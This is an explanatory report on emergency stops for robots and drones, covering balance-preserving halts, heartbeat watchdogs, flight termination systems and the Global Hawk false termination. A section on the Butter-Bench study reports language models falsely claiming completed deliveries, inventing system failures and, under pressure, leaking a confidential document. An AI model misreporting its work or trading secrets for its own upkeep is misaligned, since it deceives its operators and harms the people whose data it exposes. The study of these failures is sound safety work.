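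Agility unveiled Digit 5 in mid-September 2026 as a robot for work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It moves aside or stands still when a person is some distance away, and sits down when someone comes very close. These responses depend on its sensors detecting the person. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, would describe the sensors only as several kinds of vision-based sensor. The claim that Digit 5 can work safely beside people is Agility's own. NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's safety computer, describes an inspection of Digit's safety software that precedes final certification by a third party.

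Neura Robotics, a German company, takes another approach with its two-legged 4NE1, which weighs about 80 kilograms. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that when 4NE1 detects a fault, such as a knee that has stopped responding, it tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This is the maker's claim, but the idea is sound in principle, because a robot that folds up where it stands lands on a much smaller area of floor than one that topples. The joints have to give way in a suitable order, however. A limp knee helps the robot fold, but if the knee has jammed straight, the robot can tip over the stiff leg.

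Mechanical locks stop the joints from moving. Satyress, a Californian company, has proposed them for ThreeHalves, a horned robot about 2.1 metres tall with a human-like torso on four legs. A person would control it remotely. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a Newsweek article republished by ChinaTechNews.com, describes the company's published instructions for disabling it. The robot needs compressed air to move, and when the pressure drops, brakes and pin locks hold it still. GeenStijl's *Eindelijk. 2 meter lange Centaur-robot met kettingzaag en Baphomet-hoofd* quotes the company as saying the air reservoirs in the chest and body can be "pierced by projectile or sharp instrument". The step before that is a raised palm, which myweekend.ru's *Калифорнийский стартап представил робота-кентавра для опасных миссий* describes as the signal to halt.

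Like the spring-applied brakes on a robot arm, the air brakes could work even if all the robot's computers failed. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested them. According to bzh.life's *Стартап створив двометрового робота-кентавра*, Satyress has published only still images, diagrams and descriptions, with no video of the robot moving. Мир фантастики's *В США показали жуткого робота-кентавра для работы при лесных пожарах и завалах* says the company has disclosed nothing about certification. Puncturing a pressure vessel is dangerous, and a bullet that misses it can hit someone. A locked arm can also keep holding a running chainsaw, one of the tools shown in the company's images, so the stop must cut the tool's supply too.

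Locks work better on four-legged robots than on two-legged ones. A four-legged robot that freezes while its centre of mass is above its feet stays up. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step becomes a rigid body with one foot on the ground and falls much like the rod in the calculation.

Dexmate, another Californian company, avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheels. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal that the battery and electronics sit in the base, keeping the centre of mass low, and that the robot "will not fall". That cannot be true on every slope, but a low centre of mass does make a robot harder to tip over. If the wheels are 30 centimetres from the centre and the centre of mass is 40 centimetres up, the robot has to tilt by 37 degrees before it tips. If lifting a heavy load raises the combined centre of mass to 90 centimetres, 18 degrees is enough. The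 robot needs no working sensors or software to stay upright, but it needs brakes on a slope and cannot handle stairs or rough ground.

### The fail-passive gap

A factory also needs evidence that a stop works often enough. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, four Siemens researchers (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of that evidence they could gather for a humanoid. They call a machine fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power. The standards for machine control circuits and stop categories assume such a machine. But a humanoid stays safe only while its controller keeps it balanced, and the methods used to certify a power cut do not cover that controller. The researchers call this the fail-passive gap.

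They built a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres in which a Unitree G1 picked up a one-inch cube, carried it beside a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it, guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button sent signals to a safety controller outside the robot, which sent the stop command by radio. The radio link used the PROFIsafe protocol, which numbers and checks its messages and has a watchdog timer that expires if they stop arriving.

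The paper defines one stop function, SF-1. When someone crosses the light curtain or presses the button, the system must command the robot to stop, and the robot must come to a stable, balanced standstill. It must not move again until a person acknowledges a manual reset. If the radio link fails, the watchdog expires and the robot must stand still. The light curtain is the main protection, and the button supplements it.

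Ding and colleagues divide this function into detection, evaluation and reaction. Certified components carry out the detection and evaluation, and established methods can assess both. To demonstrate the method, the paper uses figures from a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop, in which two contactors cut the power:

| Part of the ordinary stop | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Detection: the button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
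| Evaluation: the safety controller and its modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total meets performance level e, but it is based on the failure rates of the example's parts, which Ding and colleagues did not recalculate for the humanoid's cell. In that cell, a radio message and the robot's own balance controller replace the contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for that combination. Without that rate, Ding and colleagues could not calculate a total for the cell, so they do not claim that the whole system is certified or meets level e.

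Ding and colleagues also left the robot's obstacle stop out of the safety argument because they had not established its performance level, its ability to detect its own faults or its independence. The obstacle stop uses an onboard lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and may well prevent collisions. The program that receives the stop command on the robot has no safety rating either, because it runs on an ordinary computer. They say only tentatively that the halt resembles a category 1 stop, since they have not verified whether or when the robot removes power.

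The timing figures show where most of the delay comes from:

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measurement and configuration |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
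| Robot comes to a stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the total for the longest measured radio delay. If the radio message takes the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is closer to 1.3 seconds.

The delay determines how far the light curtain must be from the robot. The relevant ISO standard assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so a 1.1-second delay requires 1.76 metres, plus an allowance for how far a body part can reach through the beams before they detect it. The 1.76 metres alone is more than the cell's shorter side. The robot can also walk towards the person, and Ding and colleagues limit this by restricting its speed and the points it walks between.

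Ding and colleagues tested the robot's response to a lost connection by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the network cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but if the trials were independent, 12 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They leave the reliability of the stop, the rate of false trips and the full measurement of stopping distances to a later study.

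The paper also warns that a humanoid can lose its balance if it halts too abruptly, whereas for most machines a faster stop is safer, up to the limits of the mechanism. The humanoid's controller therefore has to stop it as quickly as it can without making it fall. A robot with one foot in the air needs longer to stop, and the distance to the light curtain has to allow for that.

### A standard still in draft

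No published standard yet covers this kind of stop. In the presentation *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, a director at the standards body ASTM International, ranks stability as the leading safety concern for humanoids and argues that existing standards do not fully cover dynamic balance. The main effort to fill the gap is ISO 25785-1, on industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, which ISO had circulated to committee members for comment. TecnoAndroid reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it before a vote among member countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that ISO's expert panel expects to publish it by mid-2028.

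Agility plans to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so the robot will probably reach factories before the standard does. The company is also helping to write the standard. Tech Briefs (2025) lists the leaders of the American delegation as Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics and Carole Franklin of a robotics trade association. Makers know these machines best, but they have an interest in requirements that their own designs can meet.

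The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It leaves out household robots, so a humanoid in a kitchen would fall outside the standard even after publication. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, which would probably exclude ThreeHalves. A second part will cover how factories install and use the robots.

### When the balance controller may be at fault

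The controlled-stop program that Long and colleagues built uses the direction of gravity, the body's rotation, the positions and speeds of the joints, and the previous motor command. It doesn't use a map, camera images or task instructions, so a robot that has mistaken a child for furniture or accepted a forged order can still stop on its feet once something triggers the stop. But the robot could step off a ledge while stopping, because the program cannot detect the edge.

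False readings of the robot's own body are much more dangerous. If the orientation sensor is wrong by five degrees and the controller holds the whole body at that angle, a centre of mass 85 centimetres above the ankles sits about 7 centimetres too far forward. An error of ten degrees puts it 15 centimetres too far forward, which could be beyond the toes. The robot then has to keep stepping to stay upright, despite the order to stand still.

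A wrong orientation reading can make the stop fail and also make it look feasible, because both of Long and colleagues' estimates of whether the robot can stop use a subset of the readings that guide the stopping program. This is a common-cause failure. Requiring the two estimates to agree protects against a mistake in one of them, but not against false data that reaches both.

The argument for cutting power immediately is that it does not depend on any parts that may be faulty. The fall lasts about a second and reaches roughly as far as the robot is tall, and the robot then has no power to move. If the motors stay on, a robot with a faulty controller can keep walking, kicking or grasping until its battery runs down.

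The case for a controlled stop is that the controller is usually still working when a stop is triggered. A person may have crossed a light curtain, in which case the robot could fall on them, or the radio may have lost its signal. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics argues that an immediate power cut can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it, and recommends slowing, rerouting or pausing the robot before resorting to a full stop. His company sells safety controllers for robots, so it has a commercial interest, but the fall calculation supports his concern.

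A rough rule can compare the two. Let q be the probability that a controlled stop works, F the expected harm from the fall after a power cut, and M the expected harm if a controlled stop fails and the robot keeps moving. If a successful stop harms nobody, the controlled stop is better when

(1 − q)M < F, or q > 1 − F/M

If a failed stop would do four times as much harm as a fall, the controlled stop has to work more than 75 per cent of the time. A healthy G1 easily exceeds that in simulation. The success rate may be far lower for a robot with false joint readings, and Long and colleagues' figure of 96.4 per cent can't be used to estimate it, because it comes from a test of unfamiliar movements. When nobody is within reach of a fall, F is close to zero and cutting power is better even if the controller is probably healthy.

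A timed category 1 stop can combine the two methods if the robot uses the time to stop and sit down before separate hardware cuts its power. If the timer allows three seconds, a faulty robot that keeps walking at 1.5 metres per second can travel 4.5 metres before it falls. Limiting its speed to 0.5 metres per second reduces that to 1.5 metres. Operators can keep that much floor clear in a fenced work cell, but people usually can't do so in a kitchen.

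## Stopping a robot from a distance

A person who sees a mobile robot misbehave is often too far away to press a button on its body, and reaching the button can be dangerous even for someone nearby. Mobile robots therefore usually need an emergency stop that works by radio.

The obvious design is a button that transmits a stop command to the robot. If the robot is behind a steel wall or the transmitter's battery is flat, the command never arrives and the robot keeps moving. Because the link carries nothing until an emergency, a broken link looks the same as a working one, and the operator gets no warning. Repeating the command helps against brief interference. If the link loses half its messages at random, the chance that ten in a row fail is about one in a thousand. But repetition doesn't help if the robot is out of range.

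A wired emergency stop uses normally closed contacts, so a broken wire stops the machine. A radio stop can work the same way if the operator's transmitter continuously sends a signal that allows movement and the robot stops when it loses that signal.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

The repeated signal is called a heartbeat, and the timer that acts on its absence is called a watchdog. They work together as follows:

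1. The transmitter sends a short message at a fixed interval, for instance every 50 milliseconds.
2. The receiver on the robot checks that the message is undamaged and newer than the last one, usually with a checksum and a running number.
3. A valid message restarts the watchdog's countdown.
4. If no valid message arrives before the countdown ends, the watchdog stops the robot.
5. The robot stays stopped when the signal returns, until a person resets it.

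The operator can stop the robot deliberately by pressing a button that ends the heartbeat. The transmitter can also send an explicit stop message, so that the robot stops before the countdown ends. If that message is lost, the watchdog still stops the robot.

Hold-to-run control applies the same principle to the operator's hand. The robot moves only while the operator holds down a button, so it stops if the operator faints or drops the control. This could also have helped in Shaoxing, where a humanoid kicked the remote out of its operator's hand. Many hand controls for industrial robots have a three-position switch that also stops the robot when the operator squeezes it hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it.

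Over a radio link, hold-to-run control also needs a watchdog. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two trash barrels on motorised wheels that hidden operators steered around two New York plazas for about 20 hours in total. The motors idled unless an operator held down a button on a gamepad. During early testing, one robot went out of range just before a stop command could reach it. Its motor controller kept executing the last command it had received, and no program at the operator's end could stop it.

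To address this, the team put a watchdog on the motor controller board itself that shuts down the motors after one second without a message. When the robot should stand still, the operator's system keeps sending commands with a speed of zero, so the motor board can distinguish an idle operator from a broken link.

Commands went from the gamepad over Wi-Fi to a small computer on the robot and then to the motor board, so a watchdog on the board can detect a break anywhere along the way. This works only if nothing in between produces messages of its own. If the robot's computer repeated the last command at regular intervals, it would keep restarting the countdown after the Wi-Fi had failed. Stale messages can have the same effect, and Bu and colleagues suggest discarding old commands when communication is delayed.

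They also considered a physical button counter-intuitive on a robot that moves around. A button on the body would still have helped passers-by, who believed the robots were autonomous and could not have known whom to ask to stop them.

A heartbeat signal shows only that the link works. A robot that has mistaken a child for furniture still receives heartbeats, so it keeps moving until the operator notices the mistake and releases the control.

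### Choosing the timeout

The robot keeps moving while the watchdog counts down, so the timeout adds to the delay in the stopping-distance formula. At 1.5 metres per second, a timeout of 0.5 seconds adds 0.75 metres of travel. A shorter timeout reduces that distance but causes more false trips, because radio links lose some messages even when nothing is wrong.

Suppose that the transmitter sends a heartbeat every τ seconds, the link loses a fraction p of them at random, and the watchdog stops the robot after n losses in a row. The average time between false trips is then

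τ(p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p)

With 20 heartbeats a second, this gives:

| Timeout | Extra travel at 1.5 m/s | Time between false trips, 10% of messages lost | Time between false trips, 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 9 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 18 years | 3.4 hours |
| 1.0 s | 1.50 m | practically never | 65 years |

On the better link, a timeout of half a second is clearly worth the extra 45 centimetres. On the worse link, it still causes two or three false trips in an eight-hour day, and owners will be tempted to lengthen the timeout or bypass the watchdog. Each false trip could also make a humanoid fall.

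Real links often lose messages in bursts, which makes them less reliable than the formula suggests. A robot that passes behind a metal rack may receive nothing for two seconds, long enough to trigger a stop under every timeout in the table. Sending heartbeats more often would not help, because the robot would miss all of them during the gap, but a second transmitter or a better-placed antenna might. The designer can also allow longer timeouts at lower speeds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels only 0.75 metres during a 1.5-second timeout.

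Aviation has a similar limit on interruptions to the link between a pilot on the ground and an uncrewed aircraft. The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024) defines a decision time, the longest interruption allowed before the link counts as lost. During an interruption, the pilot cannot manage the flight safely and promptly enough for the airspace, so the limit should be shorter in crowded airspace than in empty airspace.

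### Ending a flight on purpose

A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is when its link fails, but an aircraft has to keep flying or come down. Many uncrewed aircraft respond with a "fly home" routine that returns them to the launch site or another safe area. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), guidance for US military test ranges, calls for the ranges to verify that this routine keeps the aircraft inside its assigned airspace and over unpopulated ground. The routine depends on a working autopilot and a correct position, so an aircraft with a false position can fly to the wrong place.

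A flight termination system deliberately crashes an aircraft when the autopilot or the position is wrong. The Range Commanders Council's *FTS Commonality*, whose current edition dates from June 2025, sets the requirements for these systems. On an aircraft with an autopilot, the termination system must be independent of the ordinary control link and must override it. If the system has redundant halves, each needs its own power source. Termination cannot be cancelled once it starts. The aircraft must become unstable so that it cannot glide, and it must come down inside an area that the range has cleared of people. On a winged aircraft, turning the control surfaces to force it out of controlled flight may be preferable to using explosives.

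The standard also requires a reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that by trial alone would take about 3,000 terminations in a row without a failure. The Range Commanders Council instead accepts compliance with its design rules, tests of the components and checks of the whole system before flight. The figure has to be mostly an engineering judgement because each successful termination destroys the aircraft.

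NASA (2023) calls a flight termination system "fail-destruct", as opposed to fail-safe. Duplicating the receivers makes the system more likely to work, but also more likely to fire by mistake. Suppose either of two receivers can end the flight, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to act and the same chance of firing wrongly. If they fail independently, both fail to act once in 10,000 flights, but at least one fires wrongly about twice in 100. According to NASA, preventing a false termination therefore depends on protection inside each unit. Where a false termination would kill a crew, NASA requires the system to withstand two faults without firing.

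A deliberate crash is acceptable only over empty ground. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) examined alternatives for drones that fly over populated areas, out of range of local termination transmitters. It aimed to develop a standard for recovering these aircraft safely.

### A kill switch for groups of drones

The US Army Research Laboratory built a simpler system for its own drone tests. Its procedures assigned one operator and one safety observer to each aircraft, which becomes impractical with a swarm. An operator may also be unable to tell which drone has malfunctioned. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a ground station from which one person can disable any of eight drones, or all of them at once.

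Each drone carries a unit with its own radio, battery and small controller board. On command, a relay in the unit cuts power to the drone's flight controller, and the drone crashes. The unit can still act if the flight controller has failed. A switch at the ground station restores power, but the flight controller restarts with its motors disarmed, so a falling drone cannot recover.

The ground station sends a heartbeat 6.67 times a second, and each unit replies with its number. If a unit does not reply for 15 cycles, or about 2.25 seconds, its light on the panel goes out, but the drone keeps flying because the relay stays closed unless a command opens it. Marshall and Everson chose this design so that a failed part in the kill switch could not bring down a healthy drone.

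The system is therefore a stop command, so a lost message leaves the drone flying. The heartbeat only partly makes up for this weakness, by warning the operator when a command might not get through. The choice is defensible on a closed range where the drones also have software fail-safes and every false trip destroys an aircraft, but it would be much less so for a delivery drone over a town.

In modest bench tests, with an indicator lamp in place of each relay, all eight units responded within a fraction of a second. The confirmations sometimes arrived late because the ground station's radio could not process all the replies at once. With an earlier message format, more than twenty 19-byte messages at the same time crashed the radio until it was switched off and on, so the designers shortened each message to a single byte.

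In an open field, they then tried the switch on a drone on the ground 7 metres away with its rotors spinning. The flight controller lost power within a fraction of a second, but the rotors turned for another 2.5 seconds because the motors' speed controllers had a separate supply. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 37 metres in that time. To test the range, they drove another unit 664 metres away in a truck. The heartbeat dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until they adjusted the antenna. A half-second watchdog on the same link could have crashed a drone at each dropout. Marshall and Everson did not test the system in flight and recommend doing so before anyone relies on it.

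### The loss of a Global Hawk

On 29 March 1999, a flight termination system destroyed a Global Hawk prototype that had nothing wrong with it. The aircraft was the second prototype of the Global Hawk, a large, high-altitude reconnaissance drone built for the US Air Force. It had been flying for about 20 minutes when it crashed on the test range at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to the Air Force release *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999). Nobody on the ground was hurt.

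NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records that a Global Hawk aircraft received commands to arm and destroy itself from a range not involved in the flight. Nobody had decided to stop the aircraft; the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where staff were testing a termination transmitter for Global Hawk flights the following month. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive. *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the test programme, puts the loss at $45 million and concludes that Global Hawk "responded exactly as designed".

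The two ranges had not coordinated their frequencies. Flight International reported that Air Force rules required this only within a single training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. Those rules suited aircraft that flew lower. On flat ground, a receiver one metre up has a line of sight to transmitters up to about 4 kilometres away, but at 12,000 metres that distance is about 450 kilometres. Staffing may also have played a part. The team was repeating a flight it had aborted three days earlier, and the person who normally coordinated frequencies at Edwards was on leave. *Innovative Development* adds that no human on board or on the ground could disregard the false command.

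An earlier account by Norris, also in Flight International, describes a different mechanism, with three tones and a transmitter more than 250 kilometres away. If the first tone stopped, the aircraft would return to land. The second armed the termination system, and the third prevented it from firing. Norris reports that the aircraft was banking when the false signal arrived and briefly lost a signal that should have protected it. NASA's summary does not mention this loss. In both accounts, the receiver could not identify the source of a signal.

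A second false termination followed in November 2001. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) describes how a missile's termination system destroyed it in normal flight while control was being transferred from a ground transmitter in Alaska to one on an aircraft. Any robot that changes operators goes through such a handover, during which it needs to follow exactly one of them.

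### Proving who sent the command

The two losses helped persuade the Air Force and NASA to encrypt termination commands, according to *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011). The common older system recognised a simple sequence of three tones. Its replacement uses digital messages encrypted with Triple DES, with extra data that lets the receiver correct transmission errors. NASA and the Air Force accepted the first version for operations in March 2010, 11 years after the Global Hawk crash. Tow reports about 80 uses by early 2011, half of them in flight, with no failures. If those uses were independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

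Encryption hides a message's contents, but a robot also needs authentication, which is proof that an authorised sender produced the message. The robot and the transmitter typically share a secret key, which the transmitter uses to compute a short code from the command, the robot's identity and a running number. It sends this code with the message. The robot repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match and the number is new, so an outsider cannot forge a command or replay an old one.

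The message or the key has to identify one aircraft, and preferably one flight. The staff at Nellis were preparing to fly Global Hawks themselves, so they might well have held a valid key. If both ranges had used one key for the whole fleet, the aircraft would have accepted the false command as genuine. The Army's single-byte messages have no room for a code, so any protection would have to come from the radio that carries them. The European draft standard on ending drone flights, *Aerospace series*, covers descent, impact and testing but excludes IT security from its scope.

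Security researchers have published weaknesses in several commercial robots that could let outsiders send them commands. A prankster, thief or saboteur could misuse a radio stop command that anyone can send, and it can stop every robot within range. A button on a robot's body limits the abuse, because the person has to be present and can stop only one machine.

A stop that requires credentials has the opposite fault, because people who need to use it may be unable to. The operator may have fainted, the phone that holds the key may have a dead battery, or the owner may have replaced the transmitter without pairing the new one. A bystander who sees a robot pinning someone against a wall has no credentials and so cannot use the stop.

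The best balance depends on the consequences of a false stop. A slow, wheeled robot that halts in a corridor is a nuisance, so anyone should be able to stop it, at least with a button on its body, and the owner can require credentials to restart it. A drone over a street may injure someone when it comes down, which justifies requiring authentication for its termination command, no matter who is allowed to send it.

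A heartbeat removes part of the conflict, because the robot can authenticate the permission to move instead of the order to stop. The operator proves their identity at the start of the session. In an emergency they only have to let go of the button, so no password or key can fail at that moment. However, anyone who jams the radio signal can stop the robot, and cryptography can't prevent that. If the robot relies on a stop command instead, jamming keeps it moving when the operator wants it to stop. For most ground robots, an unwanted stop is less harmful than a failure to stop.

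### Permission withdrawn in the middle of a task

An operator may also withdraw a robot's permission to act when there is no emergency. For example, a customer may cancel a delivery, a shift may end, or a supervisor may find that the order came from the wrong person. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, because a safe action can still be unauthorised. He also warns that stopping a physical action midway can create a risk.

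A kitchen robot might be carrying a pan of boiling water when its permission ends. If it freezes, the pan stays in the air at chest height, and if it loses power, it may drop the pan. It is no longer allowed to finish the recipe, but it should put the pan down on the nearest clear surface, let go and stand still. If it hasn't picked up the pan yet, it can just halt. A robot that is lifting a patient out of bed should lower the patient back onto the bed before it halts.

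Gill-Lakhowal proposes that engineers define and approve such exits in advance. Some factories already have suitable ones in PackML, a standard for the operating states of packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for the steps of batch processes, but he advises checking that they cover every case. He also recommends recording who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors. Each exit should be the shortest safe way to stop, so that a robot can't use it as a pretext to finish most of its task.

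To choose the right exit, the robot must correctly detect its current state. A robot that wrongly registers its gripper as empty may open it and drop the pan. Separate hardware should therefore limit the exit to, for instance, ten seconds and then trigger a protective stop. The emergency stop must be able to override the exit at any point. The robot's permission to work can also expire unless the operator renews it every minute or so. A robot that loses its link then finishes at an approved exit instead of continuing indefinitely under an old order.

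Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing these exits by withdrawing permission at random points and comparing what the robot does with the approved plan. Random tests can miss a short dangerous phase. If the robot spends 2 per cent of the task handing over a hot pan, engineers need about 150 random withdrawals for a 95 per cent chance of testing that phase at least once. They can deliberately withdraw permission during the phases they know are dangerous and use random tests to find the ones they have overlooked.

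## Deciding when to stop a robot that is confused

Stop buttons, brakes and radio links act only after a person or an automatic system decides that the robot should stop. That decision is hard when the robot is confused. Its motors follow the commands and the commands follow from its estimates, so its software registers no error and records the task as going well.

The decision can come from a person who is watching, from a check that the robot's software runs on itself, or from a separate runtime monitor. Each of them misses different mistakes:

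| Trigger | Robot wrong about its surroundings | Robot wrong about its instructions | Robot wrong about its own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching person | Can see the hazard, but may look away or react too late | Can spot the mistake if they know what the order meant | Can see odd movements, but not a false battery or joint reading |
| Self-check | Often uses the same wrong estimate | Compares the action with the misunderstood order and finds a match | Often relies on the faulty reading |
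| Runtime monitor | Can detect the error if it has its own sensor | Detects only actions that break a fixed rule | Can detect the error if it measures the same quantity another way |

### The watching person

A person can use knowledge that no sensor provides, such as whose medicine is on the tray. But people hesitate when they can't tell whether a movement is a mistake. In the dance study by Benford and colleagues, a robot arm swung down during an improvisation and touched a dancer's back. The woman responsible for the stop button was watching closely with her hand over it. She visibly tensed but did not press it. She said afterwards that she thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose, and that she had asked herself whether her own discomfort was a good enough reason to shut the robot down.

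She was right, since the dancer had enjoyed the improvisation and ducked in time. In the near-accident at the same workshop, the operator who did press the button had also worried about interrupting someone who was enjoying the dance. One participant said that three people would have three different stopping points. A team can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on what calls for a stop, such as any contact above the waist.

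Attention also fades when nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Robot supervisors may have even less to report. If a robot has one dangerous hour in 10,000, someone who watches it for 2,000 hours a year will see one such hour every five years on average.

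Giving that person 20 robots raises the number to four a year, but leaves only three seconds a minute for each robot. If the supervisor looks at the robots in turn, they have about a one in twelve chance of seeing any part of a dangerous movement that lasts two seconds. They then still have to recognise the danger and press the button.

### What a robot can check about itself

A self-check runs all the time and can use internal values that no observer sees. It works best when it compares two measurements that ought to agree, such as the position of a gripper's fingers and the pressure on them. The robot can also act to find out more. Gao and colleagues point out that a small push reveals how an object responds to force.

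Many checks rely on the estimate that is wrong, as when a robot compares a false position with a stored boundary. Old estimates cause the same problem. Gao and colleagues note that the surroundings keep changing while the robot computes, so a target can be out of date before the robot moves. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in half a second. A simple check on the age of each estimate would catch this error, but a check on the robot's confidence in the estimate might not.

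Detecting a failure is also easier than finding its cause. A robot may miss a grasp because its information about the object's position was out of date, its grip was unsuitable, or its hand moved too late. A robot that simply tries again is acting as if the cause has gone away. If it has mistaken a person's hand for a cup, the second attempt may do more harm than the first.

### When a language model does the planning

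Language models can describe a scene in words and reason about it, which might help them notice their own mistakes. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of practical judgement on a real robot in *Butter-Bench*. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in everyday jobs. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. A language model chose its actions one at a time, such as driving forward, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map, sending a message or returning to the charging dock.

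The robot had to do six tasks involved in delivering butter in an office, and each model attempted each task five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of its attempts. Three people who steered the robot through a web interface, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the building, averaged 95 per cent. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specially for reasoning about robots, completed only 27 per cent.

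One task tested whether the robot would detect a wrong assumption. The map marked where the user sat, but the user had moved. The robot had to notice that the seat was empty and then ask or keep looking. All six models failed in all five attempts, while the human operators always succeeded. The operators had the same camera images and map as the models, so the models had the information needed to detect the mistake.

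Another task required the robot to wait until the user had taken the butter. The models waited in 10 per cent of attempts, compared with 67 per cent for people. In one run, Grok 4 reported the delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later. The model had treated its own message as proof of the handover. A robot that let go of a patient or a hot pan on the same reasoning could injure someone.

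The robot's body caused further confusion. During testing, a model tried to drive down stairs until the researchers stated in its instructions that it had wheels. It then avoided stairs when it recognised them, but it often could not tell stairs from ramps. When it moved closer to photograph some stairs for a warning, it steered badly and drove over the edge. A floor-facing sensor that cuts the wheel motors at an edge could have stopped the robot without having to recognise stairs.

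In one case from early development, a robot's battery had fallen to 19 per cent and its charging dock had malfunctioned, but the instruction to dock kept repeating. At first the model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave a sensible diagnosis and recommended that a person step in. After about twenty failed attempts, it was producing pages of theatrical text reporting corrupted memory and total system failure, neither of which it had measured. The battery level, voltage and current it quoted were the same each time.

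Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but produced nothing like the earlier monologue. The case is still useful for designing monitors. A program that searched the model's text for signs of trouble would have found many but misdiagnosed the problem. A counter that halted the robot and called a person after three failed dockings would have been simpler and more dependable.

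The researchers later used a low battery and a supposedly broken charger to pressure the models. They offered to repair the charger if the robot sent a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent one, possibly because it had not recognised the document as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but described where the laptop was. A monitor that checks only speed and distance would have detected no problem in either case, because the robot was moving safely.

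These percentages are rough because they come from five attempts per task on one robot in one building, and later models may do better. The scoring is also biased against models that seek more information, which matters for safety. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, turned to get a better view, lost its bearings and headed back to base. This counted as a failure, although Sharrock and colleagues say that gathering more information is generally desirable when a model is uncertain. Developers who train a model only to raise its completion rate could teach it to guess instead of checking.

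### Asking for help

A robot that can measure its uncertainty can pause and ask before it acts. Deciding how uncertain it must be before it pauses is difficult, because a language model's stated confidence may bear little relation to how often it is right. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets this threshold from the model's past errors using conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of a single one. *Concept and Prototype of an "Asimov Box" for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026) illustrates conformal prediction with a picture of a squirrel, for which the method returns a set of labels that should include the right one with 90 per cent certainty.

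For a robot, the procedure is as follows:

1. Engineers collect N example situations and record the right action for each.
2. The model assigns a probability to each of several possible actions. The error score for an example is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action.
3. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. They take the score in position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
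4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose there are 99 examples and ε is 10 per cent, so k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.2. Now suppose someone tells the robot to put the metal cube in a container, but there are two on the table. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, both stay in the set and the robot asks which one. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06, only the first stays in the set and the robot picks up that cube.

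The method guarantees that

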